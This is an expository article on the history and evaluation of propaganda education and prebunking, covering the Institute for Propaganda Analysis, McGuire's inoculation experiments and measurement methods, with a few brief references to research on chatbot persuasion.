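# What propaganda education and prebunking programs teach about defending against AI persuasion

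## Propaganda, persuasion and how a defence is measured

Propaganda education and prebunking are attempts to teach people to resist manipulation before they meet it. The effort goes back to the 1930s, when American educators gave schools and study groups lists of propaganda devices such as name calling and the bandwagon. In the 1960s, psychologists tested a related idea, "inoculating" beliefs against attack. Since the late 2010s, researchers and technology companies have turned that idea into online games and short videos. Most of these programs prepared people for speeches, broadcasts, advertisements or news headlines, whereas a chatbot can answer objections. AI persuasion is a change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices that an AI system causes through the text or conversation it produces. Much of the evidence on whether teaching people in advance could protect them from it comes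 from the older programs.

### Persuasion, manipulation and propaganda

Persuasion, in the widest sense, is any attempt to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Rational persuasion does this by giving reasons, and coercion by making threats that leave no reasonable alternative. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both but disagree about what it is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most of their proposals into three families.

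Philosophers define manipulation in several ways, each with counterexamples. One definition is influence that bypasses the target's reasoning, typically by staying hidden. This fits subliminal advertising but not a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Broadening it to all non-rational influence would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which work on feeling but which few people would call manipulative. A second definition is trickery, in which the manipulator induces a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, as Iago does to Othello. This leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which need no trick. A third is pressure that falls short of coercion, which leaves out pure misdirection. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

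In one variant, proposed by the philosopher Radim Belohrad, the manipulator conceals an intention but need not conceal the influence itself. A person may know that someone is trying to sway her and still not think to resist, because she is mistaken about the purpose. If that is right, telling users what an operator has instructed a chatbot to argue for (intent disclosure) should protect them better than telling them only that it is a chatbot (identity disclosure).

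Propaganda adds organisation and a public audience. The word comes from a seventeenth-century Catholic missionary body, the Congregation for the Propagation of the Faith, and Spanish speakers still sometimes use it for ordinary election advertising. In English it is usually a criticism, and Bonard, Contesi and Marques, in *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, argue that it should be. They defend the philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross's 2002 definition of propaganda as an "epistemically defective" message (false, inappropriate, or misleading in what it connects) used to persuade a socially significant group on behalf of a political institution or cause. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939) had defined it neutrally, as roughly any expression designed to influence others toward predetermined ends. Bonard, Contesi and Marques object that this definition also covers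 a scientist honestly trying to convince her colleagues.

That is a fair complaint, but making blame part of the definition also causes problems. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944) describes people who reserve the term for promotion with "bad" ends. On their usage, American historians could not call Samuel Adams's writings for the Revolution propaganda. Nearly everyone thinks their own ends are good, so nearly everyone could deny that they use propaganda. Ross's definition avoids this by looking at the message instead of the cause, but somebody must judge the message defective before the word applies. The neutral sense seems more useful for studying defences. In that sense, propaganda is organised communication by which a sender tries to move opinion toward an end chosen in advance, whether or not the content is false or the cause is good. If the word applied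 only to bad causes, it would make no sense to ask whether a government may use propaganda for a good one.

Falsehood is a poor guide to whether something is propaganda. Bonard and colleagues borrow the example of a national news service in wartime that reports a battle with light losses and ignores another with heavy ones. Every sentence is true, but the audience gets a false picture of the war. Stanley (2015), in *Propaganda Defined*, imagines a non-Muslim American politician announcing that "there are Muslims among us". The statement is true, but the politician says it to frighten people. Sincerity does not rule out propaganda either. Stanley argues that Hitler believed what he said about Jews and also said it for strategic effect.

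Propaganda can also look like a statistical argument rather than an emotional appeal. Quaranto and Stanley's *Propaganda* discusses an 1896 book by Frederick Hoffman that used masses of statistics to argue that Black Americans were inherently sickly and prone to crime. Hoffman blamed poor surroundings when European immigrants had the same troubles, but ruled out that explanation for Black Americans. A reader who had learned only to check facts, or only to distrust strong emotion, could easily miss this inconsistency.

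### Where a defence can act

A society can try to stop a manipulative message at its source, through a law, a campaign's own rules or a developer's changes to an AI model. It can change the channel that carries the message, for instance the algorithm that decides what a social media feed shows. Or it can help the listener resist the message, either before or after it arrives.

Fact-checking and debunking come after people have encountered a false claim. They generally reduce false beliefs, but *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* notes that fact-checks on social media often fail to reach the people most vulnerable to misinformation. It also notes that a false claim can keep influencing someone's thinking after a successful correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Chatbots make correction harder still because their conversations are mostly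 private and differ from user to user, so a fact-checker may never see the false claim.

Prebunking is any intervention that prepares people for misleading content before they see it. Its main form, inoculation, warns people of an attack and shows them a weakened version of it together with a refutation. With a bare forewarning, people learn only that someone is about to try to persuade them. Acting early is attractive because nobody has to catch each message, but listeners have to remember the lesson and notice when it applies.

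### What the trials measure

Much of the modern evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the lesson, so the groups should not differ systematically in anything else. The control group gets no lesson, or an unrelated one, and shows what would have happened without the lesson. Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later. The standardised effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers can use it to compare studies that used different scales.

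A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled eight estimates of how much inoculation improves people's choices about which headlines to share, and found a d of 0.18. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average inoculated person does better than about 57 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if inoculation had no effect.

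The simplest test of a defence is to show people a message and ask which technique it uses. A good result is also easiest to obtain on this test, because it is close to what the lesson taught. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 7,286 online participants and found that a video about emotional manipulation helped people identify emotional manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. People who recognise a technique when asked may not do so in ordinary browsing, where nobody asks. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) set out to examine this problem in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*.

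People can recognise a persuasion technique without getting better at judging whether a claim is true, because a technique is a way of presenting a claim, and true claims can be frightening too. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 749 American participants a briefing on 13 groups of persuasion strategies and a reminder that a persuasive strategy does not make a claim false. When these participants explained their ratings of false claims, they named a taught strategy in 4.1 percent of cases, compared with 1.3 percent without a briefing. Yet the gap between their ratings of true and false claims grew by only 0.23 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.15), which chance could easily produce. The gain was larger, at 0.42, for claims on topics that participants called unfamiliar.

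### Telling true from false: a worked example

Many studies have measured only whether a lesson lowers belief in false claims, which misses whether it also lowers belief in true ones. Suppose a person reads 100 true and 100 false headlines and believes 70 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. Lessons A and B both cut the number of false headlines the person believes to 25, but Lesson A leaves the number of true ones at 70 while Lesson B lowers it to 55.

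| | True believed | False believed | Gap | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 40 | 30 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After lesson A | 70 | 25 | 45 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| After lesson B | 55 | 25 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

Lessons A and B each remove 15 false beliefs, so they look equally good if only false headlines are counted. They differ in discernment, the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones. Lesson A raises discernment from 30 to 45, while lesson B leaves it at 30 because it also removes 15 true beliefs. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends using discernment as the primary outcome, then examining true and false items separately to see which changed.

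They also point out that true news is far more common than false news, which makes lesson B worse than the table suggests. If 40 of every 1,000 headlines were false, a reader who took lesson B would avoid 6 false beliefs and lose 144 true ones. The simple gap gives equal weight to a false belief avoided and a true belief lost. Guay and colleagues accept that researchers may want other weights, provided they state them in the preregistration.

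What lesson B changed is response bias, a general leaning toward believing or disbelieving everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, separates this leaning from the ability to discriminate. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, gives the example of a radar screen, where a blip may be a plane or static. An operator who reports fewer planes will raise fewer false alarms and miss more real planes, without having become any better at reading the screen. For headlines, a hit is believing a true one and a false alarm is believing a false one. The formulas are:

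d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that one half becomes 0, larger proportions become positive and smaller ones negative. Before any lesson, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, which gives a d' of about 0.78. Lesson A lowers the second figure to z(0.25), or −0.674, and d' rises to 1.20. Lesson B lowers both figures, and d' barely moves, to 0.80. A higher c means more reluctance to believe. It rises under A as well, because the person now believes fewer headlines in total, but under B it rises about twice as far. (The d' here compares true with false items, and is a different quantity from the effect size d, which compares groups of people.)

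Gawronski, Nahon and Ng note in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people have a lower threshold for accepting news that suits their own side than for news that doesn't. A lesson could widen that difference, making students quick to see manipulation only in their opponents, and the overall d' and c might not show this change. Detecting it requires testing students on both true and false headlines that favour each side.

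### Sharing, and giving way to an argument

Believing a headline and sharing it are separate decisions. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* randomly assigned people to say either whether the claims in a set of headlines were accurate or whether they would consider sharing the same stories online. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which American Democrats and Republicans distinguished true from false political information well when judging its truth, but did no better than chance when deciding what to share, even though they were more reluctant to share claims than to believe them.

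*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* considers whether people share false stories knowingly or because they forget to think about accuracy. Its experiments support the second explanation, since asking people a simple question about accuracy made them more discerning in what they later shared. Where inattention is the problem, a lesson that improves judgement may do little to change what people share unless they also remember to use it.

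The most direct outcome for AI persuasion is attitude change. Researchers measure people's attitudes before and after a persuasive message or conversation. By this measure, a defence works if people who received it shift less than the control group. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent cut the average shift roughly in half, from about 13 points to 6.3. The effect size was still only d = 0.25, which implies that individual scores had a spread of around 27 points, so a difference of about 7 points is modest compared with the variation between people.

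Recognising what a persuader is doing does not necessarily reduce its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it. The warning did not reliably make them less convinced that they had been in the right.

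Attitude change also can't be scored the way headline judgments can, because opinions on a tax or a border policy are not simply true or false. A chatbot can change those opinions with accurate facts, and a lesson in spotting falsehoods would not affect that. Being persuaded less is an improvement only when the arguments are misleading, so a trial that uses only misleading messages can't show whether people now resist only misleading arguments or have stopped responding to sound ones too.

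The history of these programs therefore bears on whether defences that people learn in advance can match AI persuasion, and whether governments, campaigns and researchers will refrain from using it for causes they believe in.

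## The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, 1937 to 1942

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis was a small New York non-profit that published a monthly bulletin, study guides and several books to help students and adult discussion groups recognise propaganda. It grew out of a reaction against the First World War, which the US government's Committee on Public Information had promoted with posters, films and songs. Many Americans who had backed the war later felt that propaganda had tricked them into supporting it.

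Clyde Miller, who ran the Institute, was one of them. Schiffrin (2022) tells his story in *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s*, partly from an article Miller wrote in 1963. In June 1918 Miller was a reporter for the Cleveland Plain Dealer. He took shorthand notes of a speech in Canton, Ohio, in which the socialist Eugene Debs spoke out against the war, and then called the federal prosecutor to say that Debs had violated the Espionage Act. Officials in Washington did not want to prosecute, but Miller and his newspaper kept up the pressure until the prosecutor went ahead. Miller testified against Debs, who received a ten-year sentence. Before going to prison, Debs suggested that they meet again some day and compare notes on who had been closer to right about the war. Miller then went to France, and within six months he had decided that Debs had been. He wrote that he had learned there "how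 propaganda worked", though he did not explain what had changed his mind. On his return he lobbied for Debs's release, which President Harding granted in 1921.

By 1937 Miller was teaching at Columbia University's Teachers College, and Edward Filene, a Boston department-store owner, became his backer. Filene loudly supported President Roosevelt's New Deal and, according to *Glittering Generalities* (Bauer, 2024), believed that newspaper publishers and bankers were colluding to turn the public against it. At a meeting in Boston that March, he asked his guests how to make Americans less susceptible to propaganda. Miller drafted a proposal with James Mendenhall, of the experimental Lincoln School in New York, and when the group met again Filene offered him $10,000 on the spot. Hobbs and McGee write in *Teaching about Propaganda* that Filene spent more than $1 million on the Institute, which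 is hard to believe. Filene died a month before the first bulletin came out. In the preface to its first bound volume, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) thanked his Good Will Fund for a $10,000 grant.

Miller recruited a board that included the historian Charles Beard, the sociologist Robert Lynd and the psychologist Hadley Cantril. In its first bulletin, in October 1937, the Institute named three ways to deal with propaganda: suppress it, answer it with counter-propaganda, or analyse it. Suppression would violate the Constitution, and Miller thought counter-propaganda was legitimate but often deepened divisions. The Institute therefore chose analysis. Its charter forbade it to engage in propaganda or try to influence legislation.

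The Institute also told its readers that most Americans wanted students to analyse propaganda, but it inferred this from a 1936 Gallup poll that had not asked about propaganda. In the poll, 62 percent of voters said that schools should teach the facts about all forms of government, including communism, fascism and socialism. The Institute argued that it followed "logically" that schools should scrutinise propaganda about these forms of government.

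### The seven devices

The Institute published its most famous lesson, an unsigned article on seven "propaganda devices", in its second bulletin in November 1937. In *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, Sproule (2001) traced the article to Miller, who was short of material for the early issues and adapted his own lectures. An earlier version had six devices, without "plain folks" and with "flag waving" in place of "transfer".

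Miller believed that propaganda fools people chiefly because they don't recognise it. Each device gets people to accept or reject something because of an emotion, before they have looked at the evidence. A reader who can name the device has a chance to stop and examine the evidence. Most of the examples below are Miller's, from the Institute's November 1937 bulletin.

| Device | What the propagandist does | Example |
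|---|---|---|
| Name calling | Gives a person or idea a bad label, so that people reject it unexamined | Al Smith, a former presidential candidate, implied that Roosevelt was a Communist by saying that the country could have only one capital, Washington or Moscow |
| Glittering generalities | Attaches a "virtue word", so that people approve unexamined | Campaigners on labour policy invoke "the right to work" or "social justice" |
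| Transfer | Borrows the prestige of a respected institution or symbol | A cartoonist draws Uncle Sam frowning at a budget for unemployment relief |
| Testimonial | Has a respected or hated person pronounce on the matter | A smoker in an advertisement reports that a Camel gives him a lift when he is tired |
| Plain folks | Poses as an ordinary person, and therefore as wise and good | A candidate raids the kitchen for his wife's apple pie in front of reporters |
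| Card stacking | Selects, exaggerates, omits or invents facts | Publicists build up a mediocre candidate into an intellectual giant |
| Band wagon | Tells people that everyone in their group has already joined | A party warns voters not to throw their votes away, because its candidate is sure to win |

Six of the seven devices are usually visible in the message itself, like Uncle Sam in a cartoon. To catch card stacking, a misleading selection of facts, the reader has to know what the writer left out. Miller admitted that it was the hardest device to detect, partly for that reason. Learning the device's name does not supply the missing facts. Card stacking also covers a great deal of effective propaganda, including the wartime news service's true but one-sided reports and Frederick Hoffman's book of racial statistics.

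The categories also overlap. A rally with flags, music and a marching crowd uses both transfer and band wagon. The overlap does little harm in a discussion group, but Sproule notes that it made the list useless to social scientists who wanted to count how often each technique appeared in a body of texts.

In 1939 the sociologist Alfred McClung Lee and the anthropologist Elizabeth Briant Lee expanded the list into the Institute's first book, *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, and gave the reader questions to ask about each device. For name calling, the reader asks what the name means, whether it has a legitimate connection with the idea under attack, and what the idea is worth without the name. The questions on the other devices similarly direct the reader to set the device aside and judge the proposal. The Lees thought a message could use a device and still be true and well-intentioned. In their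 view, a testimonial is unfair when the source is untrustworthy, or when the propagandist distorts what a good source said or makes up the quotation. Otherwise, it may simply draw attention to a useful idea. With the online games of the 2010s, researchers again considered whether manipulation techniques are any guide to falsehood.

### A passage on Father Coughlin

The Lees studied Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Detroit whose antisemitic and conspiratorial radio broadcasts had an estimated 30 million listeners. The Institute marked up political speeches phrase by phrase, using a small symbol for each device. *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis* (1995) reprints these symbols from the Lees' book. A thumb turned down stood for name calling, a gem of doubtful value for a glittering generality, an actor's mask for transfer, a seal and ribbons for testimonial, an old shoe for plain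 folks, an ace of spades for card stacking, and a bandmaster's hat and baton for the band wagon.

A passage in the book shows how the Lees expected the method to work. They write that a listener who hears the word "democracy" thinks of what she learned about it at home, at school and in church, and assumes that the speaker means the same thing. This lowers her "sales resistance". She may then find that someone has sold her an anti-democratic "Corporate State" under a "democratic" disguise, which the Lees call "one of Father Coughlin's tricks".

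A corporate state, such as Mussolini's Italy claimed to be, represents people through official bodies for each trade or industry instead of through competing parties. A listener using the Lees' questions would first ask what "democracy" means. If she decides it means that citizens can vote their rulers out, she then asks whether the proposal has any legitimate connection with that meaning, and finds that a state without competing parties probably has none. Next, she sets the word aside and considers whether she would want a corporate state under any other name. If the speaker has described the harmony between workers and employers without mentioning the lack of elections, he has also stacked the cards, but she will notice this only if she already knows something about Italy.

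The same analysis applies to the Lees' own sentence. "Disguise" and "tricks" are bad names, and "anti-democratic" encourages the reader to reject the corporate state before hearing a reason. The sentence uses the techniques that the book warns against, but a reader would be wrong to dismiss it for that reason, since the Lees may well have been right about Coughlin.

An older example has the same difficulty. In 1936 Miller and his assistant Violet Edwards illustrated name calling with Coughlin calling Roosevelt "a liar". Unlike "Red" or "Tory", "liar" is also a factual charge that might be true. A pupil taught to label it "name calling" and move on has not found out whether Roosevelt lied.

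### The ABCs

A month after the devices, Miller published "Some ABC's of Propaganda Analysis", which are much less known. He numbered them, and the Lees later gave them the letters A to G:

- Ascertain the conflict that the propaganda belongs to.
- Behold your own reaction to that conflict.
- Concern yourself with today's propaganda, which affects your income, work and health, and not only with some safe old example.
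- Doubt that your opinions are your own, since family, neighbourhood, church and occupation largely formed them.
- Evaluate your own propagandas, asking for instance whether you hold a view because your father belonged to a union or fought one.
- Find the facts before you reach a conclusion, including who the propagandist is, what he wants, and whether his interests match those of most citizens.
- Guard against "omnibus words", which mean different things to different people.

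For the last of these, Miller borrowed a test from Sam Tucker, a newspaper columnist in Decatur, Illinois. Tucker took sentences from two political speeches, one against concentrated wealth and one for private enterprise, and replaced every fine-sounding word to which he could not give a definite meaning with "blah." "True liberalism does not start as an economic system" became "True blah does not start as a blah blah." Tucker wrote that anyone who found more in the speech would have to prove it, and then prove that somebody else had understood it the same way.

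Unlike the devices, which concern the speaker, B, D and E concern the listener, and the Institute turned them into exercises in its study notes. Each member of a group wrote an "intellectual autobiography" explaining what he believed, who he got each belief from, how long he had held it and his best reasons for keeping it. A discussion leader could stop a heated argument without warning and ask why the members differed. Two or three people might sit apart and record which devices the others used, or a member might ask a friend to catch him using them. Groups also heard the same speech twice, first in a monotone and then with as much feeling as the speaker could manage, and compared their reactions.

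In principle, these exercises cover more cases than the list of devices does. A persuader, human or machine, can argue calmly from accurate facts without using any of the devices. Even then, the listener's own leanings affect how she responds, and she can still ask what the persuader wants.

Yet teachers kept the devices and largely forgot the ABCs. Hobbs and McGee, who see the ABCs as a forerunner of modern media literacy, guess that the Institute may have offended local religious and political leaders by asking pupils to treat their own families as a source of propaganda and by openly opposing racism. Sproule credits the success of the devices to their catchy names and to "the magic number of seven", but there are also seven ABCs, so the number alone cannot explain the difference. Marking may be a simpler explanation, since a teacher can mark a pupil right or wrong for spotting a band wagon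 but can hardly do so for an honest account of where the pupil's politics came from.

### Reach, and what the experiments found

The devices spread quickly. Newspapers, ministers, patriotic groups and teachers asked the Institute for reprints, and pupils at a Bronx high school wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". The Institute counted more than 400 high schools, colleges and universities in its first study programme. It corresponded with about 2,500 teachers, and the Lees' book sold about 30,000 copies.

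Historians most often repeat the Institute's claim that one million schoolchildren were using its methods by the late 1930s. That would be 400 pupils for each of those 2,500 teachers, which is possible over several years, especially since the magazine Scholastic also ran a series with the Institute. But "using its methods" could mean a term of study or a single lesson. For the Institute's monthly bulletin, Schiffrin gives 4,000 subscribers by 1938 and, from the Institute itself, more than 18,000 copies sold. That many subscribers would receive 48,000 copies a year, so the 18,000 must count something else, perhaps single copies or bound volumes.

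In 1939 Helen Davis, an English teacher in New York, described how her pupils had responded to a student's letter in Scholastic entitled "In Defense of Hitler". They checked it for errors and prejudice, wrote replies, voted on the best and sent them in, and the editors later published their own analysis. But the pupils knew their task was to find fault with the letter, so we can learn little from their success about how they would have responded to a message they were inclined to like and that no teacher had flagged.

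Several researchers of the period tried to measure resistance to propaganda directly. Biddle's experiment dates from 1932, five years before the Institute opened, so it cannot have tested Miller's bulletin. Osborn followed in 1939, Jewett in about 1940 and Edward Glaser, who had helped the Institute prepare its opinion tests, in 1941. Taba and Anderson concluded from Osborn's study that the lessons did not increase resistance, while a later paper describes the study as a success. These are secondary accounts, and as long as they contradict each other, the study should not count as evidence for or against the lessons.

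Collier's 1944 design came closest to the practical question of whether propaganda still moves people who have just analysed it. Students critically examined a piece of propaganda and then took a second test. Sproule summarizes the experimental work in one sentence, without figures, saying that researchers quickly found the seven devices did not reliably prevent propaganda from changing attitudes. He adds that Miller's list was an aid to criticism, which is a fair defence of it as rhetoric teaching but not as protection against persuasion. His summary does not rule out some benefit in some classes, but it does not support the Institute's larger hopes, such as Miller's claim in the early 1940s that its programme could "immunize" students against racial and religious hatred.

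### Naming a device without judging the claim

Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations industry and a self-described propagandist, devoted an issue of his newsletter to the Institute in the autumn of 1937. He called its approach "superficial and unscientific". He wrote that people imagine they can put a message through a sieve, drain off the propaganda and keep "nuggets of truth". Miller replied by asking who knew what "absolute" truth was, and by naming the eminent scholars on his board. Bauer observes that naming them was itself a transfer, because Miller borrowed his colleagues' prestige instead of explaining his method.

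In 1942, the sociologist William Garber made the related objection that breaking a statement into parts and examining each one coolly does not necessarily lead to understanding. A class that studies fascist speeches as a set of verbal tricks may learn nothing about the society in which those tricks succeed.

Miller and his colleagues had an answer to this, at least in principle. The Lees' questions direct the reader back to the merits of the proposal, and Miller wrote in 1941 that detecting propaganda and stopping there "may be worse than useless". The bulletin had also changed. As early as 1938 Cantril complained that "we are wearing the seven propaganda devices to a frazzle", and feared that the bulletin would become a thin sheet for elementary schools. Beard had wanted the Institute to work more like an investigative reporter, asking who was spreading an idea, who was paying and who expected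 to gain. The Institute moved in that direction, with studies of German fascism, chain stores, public relations firms and the governments of Britain and Japan. The May 1938 issue on Germany, for example, discussed the unemployment and the neglected middle class that had helped the Nazis, the kind of context Garber found missing.

Such studies are harder to apply to new cases than a list is. A reader of the issue on German fascism learned about German fascism, but to examine the next campaign in the same way, she needed another bulletin or the time and skill to do the research herself.

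### The charge of cynicism

In a 1939 article about propaganda lessons at a Missouri high school, Howard Cummings reported that the most common objection from teachers who had tried such lessons was that students became "cynical and 'smarty'". Another educator wondered in 1941 whether the lessons promoted democracy or just a feeling that no newspaper, commentator or politician deserved trust.

Miller answered that perhaps two students in 50 might go through a temporary spell of "defeatism, fatalism or cynicism", and that the great majority came out with a stronger belief in democracy. He said he wanted students to understand propaganda, not simply react against it. His figure seems to be a teacher's impression. In modern terms, the dispute was over whether the lessons improved discernment or only shifted response bias, and neither Miller nor his critics had the measurements to settle it.

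The charge became more serious as the war in Europe went on. The Institute analysed British propaganda as well as German, and the columnist Max Lerner accused it of turning Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" who looked for hidden propaganda in every warning about the Nazis. He thought the resulting indecision helped Hitler. Lerner's argument depends on the warnings being sound, and they largely were. But a method that examined only the enemy's messages would not have helped anyone decide which warnings to believe.

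### Whose politics?

In the harshest modern account, an archival study, Bauer argues that the Institute used propaganda itself while teaching people to resist it. The most striking document is a letter from June 1937, in which Filene warned Miller that he would limit his own future contributions if the project turned out to be largely a "scientific" movement instead of "real 'propaganda'" to beat the propaganda of pressure groups.

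This is strong evidence about Filene but weaker evidence about the Institute, because Filene was complaining that Miller's plans might be too scientific for him, and he died before the first bulletin appeared. The Institute's own standards are better evidence for Bauer. In its first bulletin, the Institute judged propaganda by whether it conformed to "American principles of democracy", which it defined to include the freedom to organise for better working conditions and freedom from oppression based on theories of superiority. Both were politically disputed at the time. Congress had protected collective bargaining only two years earlier, and most Black Southerners could not vote. Bauer admires these aims but objects that the Institute presented one side's programme as a neutral test for all propaganda.

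The letters between board members also show how much they worried about appearances. Beard told Miller to tone down the "heat-words" in a draft and make the reports "as colorless as a telephone book". In November 1937, Miller explained to Beard that the abstract early issues would prepare readers, "especially the more conservative readers", to accept later analyses that might otherwise upset them. Miller evidently expected conservatives to respond to those analyses with emotion rather than argument, though a teacher might defend his plan as starting with the easy cases.

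Opponents of the New Deal also accused their enemies of propaganda. In the autumn of 1937, as the Institute's first bulletins came out, the American Mercury ran a three-part exposé of the Roosevelt administration's publicity machine, and named Filene as a source of "class-war propaganda". In 1939 Cantril told Miller that people like the pollster George Gallup were constantly criticising the Institute for analysing only reactionary propaganda. Miller usually answered that reactionary propaganda made up at least 90 percent of the total. Cantril suggested an issue on the New Deal, the unions or the Communists, and a month later the Institute published one on the Communists. Leonard Doob, a Yale psychologist on the board, opposed it. He conceded that the Institute needed such an issue for the sake of its reputation, but feared it would help congressmen who liked to equate anything progressive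 with communism.

Bauer's case about the choice of targets is convincing. His further claim, that the Institute treated political disagreement itself as a threat to truth, fits the teaching materials less well. The Institute wrote in the preface to its 1938 volume that citizens must reach their own conclusions while recognising that people they like and respect are reaching opposite ones. Its instructions forbade discussion leaders to suggest conclusions. Its examples of name calling included both the Hearst newspapers' attacks on Communists and the Communist Daily Worker's attacks on conservatives. A conservative teacher could have used much of this material unchanged, but would have had to find her own examples of New Deal propaganda.

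Schiffrin is kinder to Miller and his colleagues. She stresses the hostility they faced from anti-communist newspapers and the dean of Teachers College, and thinks their work shows both the value of media literacy and its limits in a polarised society. Sproule thinks politics did more than bad teaching to ruin the devices' reputation, since opinion leaders welcomed the devices in 1937 but turned against them when they wanted to rally the country against Hitler. Both readings are compatible with most of what Bauer found. The Institute chose its subjects in a partisan way, and many of its enemies attacked it for reasons unrelated to fairness.

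### Closure

The Institute's relations with Congress worsened quickly. In 1939 Miller offered its research on American fascist groups to Martin Dies, chairman of the House committee on un-American activities. In January 1940 the Institute's bulletin criticised the Dies Committee for relying on gossip and weak evidence, and by February 1941 the committee was publicly investigating the Institute. That same winter Alfred Bingham, editor of the left-wing but anti-communist magazine Common Sense, accused the Institute's new editorial director of communist connections. When Miller asked for evidence, Bingham instead printed a note predicting that the Institute would now live up to its reputation as "a subtle propaganda agency".

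The board was dividing too. Eduard Lindeman, a former president of the Institute, resigned in 1941 because he was in "complete accord" with Roosevelt's policy of intervention in the war. "I have become a partisan," he wrote, and he thought this ended his usefulness. Other members believed that propaganda analysis would hinder the war effort, but Miller thought the country needed it even more in wartime.

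According to its farewell bulletin of January 1942, the Institute stopped because readers could easily misunderstand dispassionate analysis in an emergency, opponents of the government could misuse it, and taking up propaganda instead would cast doubt on the Institute's integrity as a scientific body. Miller had protested against this official explanation when he saw it in draft. The "simple fact", he wrote, was that the Institute had no money to go on publishing because subscribers were not renewing.

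Both explanations are probably true. Falling subscriptions would eventually have forced a decision, but a board that agreed on the value of the work might have looked for money. This board had held a contentious meeting in late October 1941, weeks before Pearl Harbor. The official reason is more troubling for anyone who hopes that such a body can stand apart from persuasion in a good cause. The Institute had promised to analyse all propaganda, but it stopped when most of its board came to support the cause that the propaganda served. It passed its unexpired subscriptions to Common Sense.

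Schools were retreating from propaganda lessons at the same time, and the National Council for the Social Studies, a teachers' association, had backed away from them by 1942. According to Sproule, pupils stopped examining the interests behind rival accounts of current controversies and instead practised reasoning from premises to conclusions, in exercises about hypothetical situations or non-political subjects.

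## McGuire's inoculation experiments and the school programs built on them

While American schools were giving up propaganda analysis, the US Army had psychologists studying how to help soldiers resist the overly optimistic view that the Second World War would soon end. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield wrote one message that gave only reasons to expect a long war, and another that also mentioned reasons to expect a short one. According to Vinson's *Resistance to Persuasion* (1978), a thesis reviewing this research, the two-sided message changed more minds among educated soldiers and those who had disagreed at first. The one-sided message did better only among less educated soldiers who already agreed.

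Lumsdaine and Irving Janis then tested what happens when an audience also hears the opposing side, in an experiment published in 1953. High school students heard a recorded talk arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. Some heard a one-sided version, and others heard a two-sided version that also raised objections. A week later, part of each group heard a second talk arguing the opposite. Among students who did not hear the second talk, the net share who had moved toward the first speaker's view was 64 percent after the one-sided version and 69 percent after the two-sided one. Among students who did hear it, the figures were 2 percent and 61 percent. Testing everyone right after the first talk would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

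The two-sided talk contained both supporting arguments and objections, so it was unclear which had protected the students. William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, spent several years separating their effects.

### Beliefs that nobody attacks

McGuire started from the idea that people defend their beliefs mostly by avoiding contrary arguments. Someone who succeeds at this stays confident but never practises answering objections, and may give way to the first good one. McGuire compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no resistance to disease. A vaccine would help that person more than vitamins, because a weakened virus stimulates the body's defences without overwhelming them. By analogy, a believer should gain more from hearing a weak objection and its refutation than from hearing more reasons to believe.

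To test this, McGuire needed beliefs that students held firmly and had never heard anyone attack. He called them "cultural truisms" and found them mostly in health. McGuire's *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961) used four: that people should brush their teeth after every meal, that they should see a doctor once a year, that they should have a yearly chest X-ray for tuberculosis, and that penicillin has been of great benefit almost without exception. On some of these truisms, three-quarters of the students he surveyed marked the highest point on a 15-point scale of agreement.

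Inoculation as McGuire designed it protects whatever a person already believes, including truisms that turn out to be wrong. For example, doctors stopped recommending yearly chest X-rays for healthy people long ago, so a student who had learned to resist arguments against them would have been resisting what became standard medical advice.

McGuire's lessons were short essays. A supportive defence gave two reasons for the belief and developed each in a paragraph. For the yearly check-up, one pair was that doctors catch illnesses early and that epidemics become less common. A refutational defence said that the belief was obviously true but that people occasionally heard misguided attacks on it. It then stated two objections, for instance that check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation in medicine, and answered each in a paragraph. The attack was an essay of about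 the same length. It said that modern research was beginning to show the belief to be somewhat mistaken, and argued for two objections in detail. To hide the experiment's purpose, the experimenter told students that they were taking a test of analytic thinking and asked them to underline the main point of each paragraph.

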